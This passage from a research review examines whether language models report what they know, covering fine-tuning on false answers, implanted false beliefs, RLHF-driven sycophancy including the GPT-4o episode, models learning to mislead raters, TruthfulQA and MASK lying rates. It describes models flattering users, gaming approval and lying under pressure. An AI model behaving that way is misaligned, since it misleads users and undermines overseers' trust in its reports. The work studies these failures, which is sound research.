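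Among the models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest grade to over 60% at the worst. All four subjects showed the same tendency. The fine-tuned models gave answers as wrong as the ones they had trained on, but when they had to choose between a right and a wrong option, their probabilities still favoured the right one. The evidence from a truth probe was more mixed. As the grade rose, the probe became worse at separating the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, so some of what it measures had moved towards the false answers.

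Wang and colleagues had found the opposite pattern: training on subtle errors was slightly more harmful than training on obvious ones. Their scoring may account for some of this, because they excluded satirical and absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

### Does false answering become general dishonesty?

People who lie often go on to protect the lie, for example by becoming defensive or inventing an excuse when caught. Current models also oversell their work and exploit loopholes, but when a user objects, they tend to seem contrite and then do it again. Some researchers argue that these models have learned local bad habits rather than a general disposition to deceive, which would require a lasting motive that their training doesn't supply.

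In 2026 researchers tried to produce that disposition in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They asked it to judge a blog author's gender from the writing alone and argue for its conclusion, which was wrong for 29% of 400 posts. They fine-tuned one copy on arguments with wrong conclusions and another on arguments with right ones, then tested both on unrelated matters, including 90 questions about topics that China censors. Both copies changed by the same amount, so it made no difference whether the conclusions they were trained on were right. The same thing happened with a Gemma model.

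They then picked 34 answers that were wrong but persuasive. A linear probe recovered the author's true gender from the activations in 74% of these cases, so the model often had the information that its answer contradicted. A copy trained on these answers repeated somewhat more of the Chinese government's framing, but it didn't lie more on the MASK test, which pressures models to contradict their beliefs. The researchers suggest that general deception may require a stable role, persistent private information and repeated success at concealment.

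This looks inconsistent with the results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, but the strength of the model's belief may reconcile them. A model is much less sure of a guess about a stranger's gender than of facts about the Eiffel Tower. If misalignment grows with how strongly the model disbelieves the answers it is trained to give, training it against a weak guess should cause little. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used far more data, with 1,672 questions for each grade of mathematics against 34 examples in the other experiment. So the claim that training on false answers does not easily lead to general dishonesty seems sound for mild falsehoods about uncertain matters, but is weaker for flagrant ones.

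### Teaching a false answer or a false belief

Training can also change what a model takes to be true. In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts from recent news and made two sets of answers that assert the same falsehood about each. A model wrote one set when instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other when given a description of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

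All the models stated the falsehoods. But in most of those trained on answers from the imagined world, a truth probe came to score the falsehood above the truth, and for 11 of the 12 facts these models were less misaligned than the ones trained on the instructed answers. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those in which the probe still favoured the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 (and 0.77 on another set of test questions). A correlation over a dozen facts can't establish the cause, and one fact, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern.

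*Believe It or Not* describes a more thorough method. The researchers wrote a detailed account of a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers cook cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbooks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, then tested whether it applied the claim as well as repeating it. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the model would set the higher temperature. It also kept to the claim when another model argued against it over four turns, and when a prompt warned it that its training had included something false.

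The model came to believe a false claim deeply only when the claim was plausible. Researchers implanted 24 claims of four kinds, from invented news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Other claims showed no such inconsistency. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated the false ones from everything true. They found one that identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before.

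Even the falsehoods that this direction detected may not show that the model still knew the truth. The direction responded partly to how hypothetical or unusual a text sounded, which may reflect the style of the invented documents rather than disbelief. An ordinary truth probe is an easier test, but it has a different weakness. It rated most of the implanted claims as true, but it did the same when a prompt had merely told the model to accept them, and the model gave up beliefs implanted by a prompt when challenged.

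*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained on false claims still held to them after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. An internal measure of falsity also dropped almost to zero for the claim a model was trained on, but not for claims implanted in other models. The researchers note that fine-tuning might have disturbed the measure itself, though this would more likely affect every claim.

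### What raters' mistakes would do

Raters supply bare answers, not thousands of documents about a world in which those answers are true. In these experiments, training on bare answers mostly changed what the models said and left much of what they knew in place. A predictor also still needs its knowledge to do its task. The SmartVault's predictor can't forget where the diamond is just because a rater labels a clip wrongly, since it has to forecast footage. Similarly, a quirky model can't forget the answers that Alice's prompts require. On this evidence, knowledge that a model uses for its task should usually outlast bad labels.

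But the same evidence shows that training can easily make a model report falsely. In most of the question sets, a small adjustment to the weights was enough to make a model answer by Bob's rule whenever his name appeared, and a score alone was enough to make Gemma lie to every rival. Systematically false labels overcame whatever bias these models had towards saying what they knew. However, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors. Mallen and colleagues compare this to the way strong students fail to copy a weak supervisor's errors. As with those students, the models would probably resist less if the mistakes were ones that people commonly make.

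None of this directly tests a model trained only on correct labels, which a truthful reporter and a human simulator would fit equally well. The closest test comes from the probes that Mallen and colleagues fitted to Alice's prompts, where the model's output agrees with the truth. Those probes found the truth more dependably in the middle layers than in the late ones. The quirky models answered truthfully in Alice's prompts, so the probes could learn from activations in which the model was using its knowledge to answer. Developers might not have such examples, because a model that had predicted its raters from the start would provide none.

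## Does training on human approval teach a model to please the rater?

The quirky models answered falsely because researchers had put false answers in their training labels. Chatbot developers don't do this, but most of them train on human approval, and people sometimes approve of false answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model (also called a preference model) learns to predict people's judgments of answers, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

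### How approval becomes a reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, a human rater's approval of it, and the reward model's score for it. Experts with unlimited time could often establish whether an answer is correct, but an ordinary rater decides within a few minutes whether to approve of it. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the reward model's score stands in for the rater's verdict, and only this score affects the chatbot.

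Developers therefore deliberately build the reward model as a model of the rater, but the chatbot doesn't have to contain one. It can score well by reporting what it has worked out, as long as raters recognize true answers. If raters systematically approve of something false, the false answer scores better, just as mistaken labels favour a human simulator.

A slight bias in approval can have a large effect if developers optimize hard against the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard setting, in which a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer so that

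new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization. In the most common way of inferring rewards from comparisons, raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ is the function that a linear probe uses to turn its sum into a probability.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters choose agreement over correction in 60% of comparisons. The two rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The trained model agrees 65% of the time at β = 5 and 94% of the time at β = 10. But if the original model was sure of the facts and agreed only 0.1% of the time, the trained model would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5. Being sure of the facts therefore gives some protection, though less as β grows.

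Training can also make a model more sycophantic when raters favour corrections on average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, gets 3. If the original model agrees half the time, weak optimization (β = 0.5) lowers that to 45%, but stronger optimization (β = 2) raises it to 85%, because it gives much more weight to the few persuasive answers. These figures are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. In their experiments, rewards often differed between agreement and correction, and these differences changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

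### Agreement, flattery and predicting the rater

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. A model may agree with a view the user has stated, or overpraise users or their work. It may also predict what a rater would judge to be correct and give that as its answer, whether or not anyone has stated a view. Only the last of these is what a human simulator does.

The SmartVault shows how far agreement and simulation can diverge. Suppose a nervous user says "I think someone has stolen the diamond", and the raters in training were people who watched the footage and believed it:

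| What happened | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter | Model that agrees with the user | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed on its pedestal | A diamond | Still there | Stolen | Still there |
| A thief took it after rigging the camera | A diamond | Stolen | Stolen | Still there |

The agreeing model is right about the theft by luck. The human simulator contradicts the user both times because a person watching the footage would. Any of the three models could also compliment the user on being observant. Agreeing with the user and simulating the rater give the same answer only when the user is also the rater, because the model can then learn what the rater believes from the user's statement.

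*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a false claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from genuine agreement with a true claim, and treats exaggerated praise as a third behaviour. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most such praise inflates the quality of what the user has produced. This is a false report if the model represents an essay as weak and calls it superb. But it is poor evidence of a human simulator, because an impartial rater would also find the essay weak. Even agreement can come from deference, approval-seeking or avoidance of conflict, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that a single sycophancy score does not show which of these caused it.

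### What raters and preference models chose

Early studies mostly measured whether models agreed with a user's stated view. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first stated an opinion, for example on politics or philosophy, and the models' answers tended to match it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on less artificial tasks.

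The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

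Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage this by analysing 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or matched the user's views better. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

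They then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers to users who held them. Some answers simply corrected the user, some also explained the mistake, and some agreed persuasively. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the simple correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

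The 95% figure partly reflects how the answers were made. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, judged by another preference model, while people wrote the corrections, which gave no detail. The "hardest" misconceptions were also those that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true. The preference model may have scored false answers highly on these because it had the facts wrong, rather than because it favoured agreement over facts it knew.

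Crowd-workers chose between answers that persuasively agreed with a user's misconception and answers that corrected it and explained why. They preferred the corrections overall, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. This bears more directly on whether training favours predicting what people would believe, because the workers were not the users who held the misconceptions. They had no internet access, so a false answer could win only by convincing them. A model that learned to predict their choices would give some false answers even if no user had stated a view.

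Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to preference data with a distinction that earlier measurements mostly lacked. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they first graded whether each user's claim was valid. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In percentage points, the results for three datasets include:

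| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers acting as users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The most common outcome in every dataset was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that people prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The preference for agreement depends on the claims and on who is judging, and much of it is justified. A language model graded the answers, but it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of a sample of 299.

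Their result also leaves an ambiguity like the one between the truthful reporter and the human simulator. If most users in the data are right, a model that confirms true claims and a model that confirms every claim both score well. They score differently only on false claims, and raters in Chatbot Arena often rewarded agreement with those too.

Developers increasingly use AI judges too, and these can have similar biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasized these values or played them down. Emphasizing them produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

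### Does optimizing approval make answers better or more convincing?

Preference data show what training rewards but not what a trained model will do. Wen and colleagues ran the closest test of this. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then trained each to maximize a stand-in for human approval, and measured approval and correctness separately.

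For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests. Human judges in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests, and their judgments correlated better with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

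Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the optimization, and they earned more for right judgments. The results were:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
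|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape behaviour, reports a fall of 1.8 points in the second setting. In the first setting, raters did worse than chance. The optimized story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The optimized programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues optimized for correctness itself, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often, so the models seem to have learned to mislead from the imperfect reward.

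Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published serious objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Neither reward model for the story task received the story, so neither could tell whether an answer was correct. The story model received only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In Chandna and colleagues' replication, the model learned to give the same answer letter almost every time, and its arguments could not have been based on knowing the correct answer.

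They then reran the setting with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories for both the model and its judge, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other story setting. The programming task has a milder version of the flaw, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

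Optimizing for approval therefore improved answers when the judge had the information to recognize good ones, and produced more convincing wrong answers when it didn't. This is weaker evidence about latent knowledge than it seems. In the original story experiment, the model had read only the beginning of the story and couldn't know the ending, so it learned to sound right about something it didn't know. Neither team ran the more relevant experiment, which would give the model the full story and withhold it from the judge.

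### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

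OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It didn't report a test that separated the effects of the changes.

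The checks before release failed for a related reason. Small-scale trials found that users liked the model, but user approval can't reveal that a model has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead because of the positive results.

This is strong evidence that optimizing for approval can produce flattery and agreement at scale, but weak evidence of human simulation. The users were the raters, and their messages often showed what they wanted to hear, so the model could please them without working out what an absent judge would believe about a question of fact. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products, but consider feedback from paid annotators importantly different.

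### Where agreement arises inside a model

Agreement is not clearly strongest in models trained on approval, nor does it clearly depend on who is watching, as we would expect if it came from seeking approval. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The seven included Pythia and OPT, which had learned only to predict text. Some of this agreement may come from copying a letter from the prompt rather than from seeking approval.

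The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Phrasing the opinion as someone else's ("They believe...") reduced agreement. Wang and colleagues also measured which answer the model favoured at each layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a preference for the right answer normally develops between layers 16 and 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, this preference never became strong, and the model came to favour the user's answer at about layer 19. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the same attention heads (the components that move information between words) carry the opinion however the user phrases it, as long as it names the preferred answer.

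Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this kind of agreement is mostly a general tendency to revise answers based on the prompt. They took questions that four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the more credible source. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

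They also varied the audience by telling the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, which counts against the idea that models tell users what they want to hear while holding back a different answer.

This result doesn't rule out a human simulator. Shapira and colleagues told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count. A reporter that had learned to answer as its raters would may do so regardless of who reads the answer, and a truthful reporter's answers wouldn't depend on the reader either. To detect a human simulator, experimenters would have to vary what the raters believed during training and see whether the model's answers to neutral questions changed to match.

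Personalization provides further evidence for the general habit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when a matching profile of the user came just before the question. It also rose when the models saw a conversation that revealed a different person's character. That shouldn't have happened if the models were predicting what this particular user believed.

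### Does the model still know better, and can training fix it?

Optimists reply that sycophancy changes what a model says but leaves its knowledge largely intact, so a little more training should correct it. The poem experiment supports the first claim, because the assistants named the right poet when asked neutrally. The quirky models support it too, because their middle layers still represented the truth when they answered falsely.

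Wang and colleagues' results complicate this. If the right answer never gains a strong lead inside the model after the user states an opinion, there may be no finished answer for the output to suppress. But their method only shows which answer the model is heading towards at each layer. The model could still represent the truth along another direction, as the quirky models did. A good test would be to fit a truth probe to questions without a stated opinion and apply it to the same questions with one.

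Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their optimized models, and it did little better than guessing. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But it was based on the contrast between answering "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?", so it tested for bad intent rather than knowledge of the right answer, which the model mostly lacked in the story task.

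The second part of the optimists' reply is true in that developers can reduce agreement quite easily. OpenAI removed much of the GPT-4o problem by changing a prompt, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on synthetic examples taught models to resist pressure from users. Developers now also look for sycophancy, as Anthropic did in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's general verdict on the newer Claude Opus 5, in its *System Card* (2026), was that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties.

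A model can agree with users less without reporting more truthfully, though. In the experiments on in-context updating, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off within each model. When they used prompts or changes to the activations to discourage agreement with users, the models also became less willing to accept well-supported corrections. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 0.90 for two smaller open ones).

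They then identified a tiny set of weights in open models that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and performance on standard benchmarks mostly held up, but the models again became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and responsiveness to correction seem to share at least part of their mechanism, so even a modest fix may remove some useful behaviour.

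*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a more precise fix, a correction to the reward that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its level in the original model while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training. To apply it, developers need prompts that reveal a belief and some way of knowing that the belief is false. They have neither when the model predicts a misconception that its raters share and nobody has mentioned. The raters would approve of the answer, and a sycophancy test those raters wrote would mark it as correct.

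## Does learning from human text teach a model to repeat human errors?

A model can learn a popular wrong answer from its training text, before any rater has approved it. If many writers claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text well will tend to make the same claim. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text.

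Other false answers come from learning too little. GPT-3, for example, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is about a tenth of the right figure. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should make fewer mistakes like this one but produce more imitative falsehoods.

### The TruthfulQA questions

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The full set covers 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is only "I have no comment", so Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative.

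A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, managed 58%. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. With an ordinary question-answering prompt, the GPT-3 models scored as follows:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
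| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The small models' advantage came from answers that were true but useless, not from knowing more, as the last column shows. These made up about 23% of the smallest model's answers and 2% of the largest's. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were informative but false grew with model size, from about 58% to 79%.

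Because Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, some of its failures might have come from odd wording. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Larger models also did worse on the original questions in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J, which hadn't been used to select them. Imitation therefore probably explains many of the false answers, though Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler weaknesses.

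### What became of the trend

Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, some of which reversed the trend and became more truthful again at the largest sizes. These models had advantages besides size. DeepMind's Gopher had learned from text filtered for scientific sources, and OpenAI's InstructGPT had trained on human preferences. Anthropic's model had been trained to answer as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty, and without this step it became less truthful as it grew.

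In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues found similar reversals elsewhere. They tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. At 540 billion parameters, scores had risen again on six of the tasks and were still falling on four. Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distracting subtask, which medium-sized models can do and large ones learn to ignore. In TruthfulQA, the distraction might be recalling what people usually say. They didn't test this explanation. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on some of the tasks where scores had risen again.

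*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that even base models, which have only learned to predict text, seem to do better on TruthfulQA as they get larger. It estimates that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the training after pretraining helps. *CHORD* (2026) still includes the benchmark in a test of methods for detecting false answers.

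TruthfulQA scores may reflect abilities other than resisting misconceptions. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 81.2% between chat models' scores on the multiple-choice version and their general capability, and 69.7% among base models. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because several wrong options often paraphrase one another and the right answer stands out.

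The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the original, so they probably hadn't been relying on the trick. But the wording of the answers still gives clues to which one is right. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

A model could get a perfect score on TruthfulQA by predicting what a well-informed person would write, since Lin and colleagues supplied a published source for every true answer. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model reports its own knowledge. Early models' failures on the test don't show that a model would predict what its raters would believe either, because most of the models tested had only learned to continue text.

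### Writers who tend to be right

A model that simply repeated the majority view in its training text would rarely correct a popular error. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models can do better by learning which writers are reliable. Careful sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, so a model can predict them more efficiently by treating them as one type of writer, which the paper calls a truthful persona. Given a question, the model infers from the context what type of writer would answer, then answers as that writer would.

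Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used a linear probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true, based on the model's activations before it answered. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is only modestly better than guessing, but it fits the claim that the question leads the model to answer in a more or less reliable voice.

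They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of Alpaca's answers true before this training and 74% after. Using 20% of the data worked about as well, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from practice at answering questions. The training answers couldn't have taught Alpaca the facts in the test, so it apparently already knew many of them and had been giving the popular answer instead.

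The improvement was much smaller on a separate collection of misconceptions, from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often right. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from learning to contradict the question. Training on false answers gives stronger evidence for a general voice, because it also lowered the share of true answers on the second collection, to 31%.

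### An arithmetic with unreliable authors

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations from imaginary authors to test whether the structure of the training text matters. Each equation follows its author's name, and each operator has a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 for a reliable author and 1 for an unreliable one.

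In one training set, some authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In the other, each author was reliable about different operators, so no group of authors was reliable overall. Joshi and colleagues then introduced new authors whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and tested the model on the fourth. With a reliable group in the data, the model gave the true answer for a new author who had been reliable on the other three operators, and the false answer for one who had been unreliable. Without such a group, it gave false answers for the most reliable new author, because that author most resembled an established author who used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

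The model also computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. One probe recovered the true result from the activations just before the answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and another recovered the false result in 79% to 96%, depending on the author. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached only 24% to 48%. If larger models work this way, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change which answer the model picks. That would explain how a few examples could change Alpaca so much. It would also fit the finding that the quirky models represented Bob's answers even in Alice's prompts.

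The persona hypothesis gives some reason for optimism. Correct labels on a modest number of questions could move a model to a reliable voice, which it would also use on questions that developers never labelled. Some labelling errors would do little harm, because a few wrong labels would fit the reliable voice badly but wouldn't make any other voice fit well.

Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with the facts that most experts in a field accept, so a model that adopts a reliable voice is still predicting what a human expert would say. In their arithmetic experiment, they assigned the labels "true" and "false" to the two meanings at random. The model would have learned the same grouping of authors if the labels had been swapped. The experiment shows that a model can learn which authors agree with one another, but nothing in it could reveal which group is right.

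A reporter that answers in an expert's voice is simulating a well-informed human. When the raters are wrong and the experts are right, its answers are more accurate than those of a reporter that simulates the raters, but training on the raters' labels penalizes it, as it would a truthful reporter.

### Mistaken, or saying what it knows to be false

When a model repeats a misconception, it may have absorbed the misconception itself, or it may have worked out the truth and said something else. Suppose that a human simulator repeats a misconception its raters hold 90% of the time. If the model has absorbed the misconception, a truthful reporter will also repeat it about 90% of the time, so the false answer is no evidence either way. If the model knows better, a truthful reporter might repeat it 5% of the time, and a single false answer then favours the human simulator by 18 to 1. (These figures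 are invented.)

Lin and colleagues didn't try to separate these cases because they thought it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate them in *The MASK Benchmark* by comparing what is true, what the model says when asked neutrally (which they treat as its belief), and what it says under pressure. They call a model inaccurate if its belief is false and dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

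Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a simple claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. A human-written prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of prompt, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues then ask the model about the claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and don't count the statement as a lie.

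The lying rate was 63.0% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are 2025 figures for models that developers have since replaced, but the trends with model size will probably hold for longer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). Larger models also gave more consistent answers to the neutral questions. Extra training therefore seems to reduce absorbed misconceptions without making models more willing to state what they know, which would make the second explanation of a false answer relatively more important as models grow.

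Ren and colleagues checked their verdicts on GPT-4o by removing the pressure afterwards and asking the model whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. In most of these cases, then, the model evidently had the information that its statements contradicted.

A lie under pressure isn't good evidence of a human simulator, because the prompt gives the model a motive that has little to do with what a rater would believe. The model may simply be doing the job it was given. Anthropic describes a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the answer. A wrong answer is evidence of a human simulator only when the model knows better, has no such motive, and gives the answer its raters would believe.

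MASK can't detect that case, because it takes the model's neutral answers as its beliefs. A human simulator gives neutral answers too, and they are its raters' opinions:

| What the model has worked out | Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misconception | The misconception | The misconception | Inaccurate but honest |
| The truth | The truth | The misconception | Accurate but dishonest |
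| The truth | The misconception | The misconception | Inaccurate but honest |

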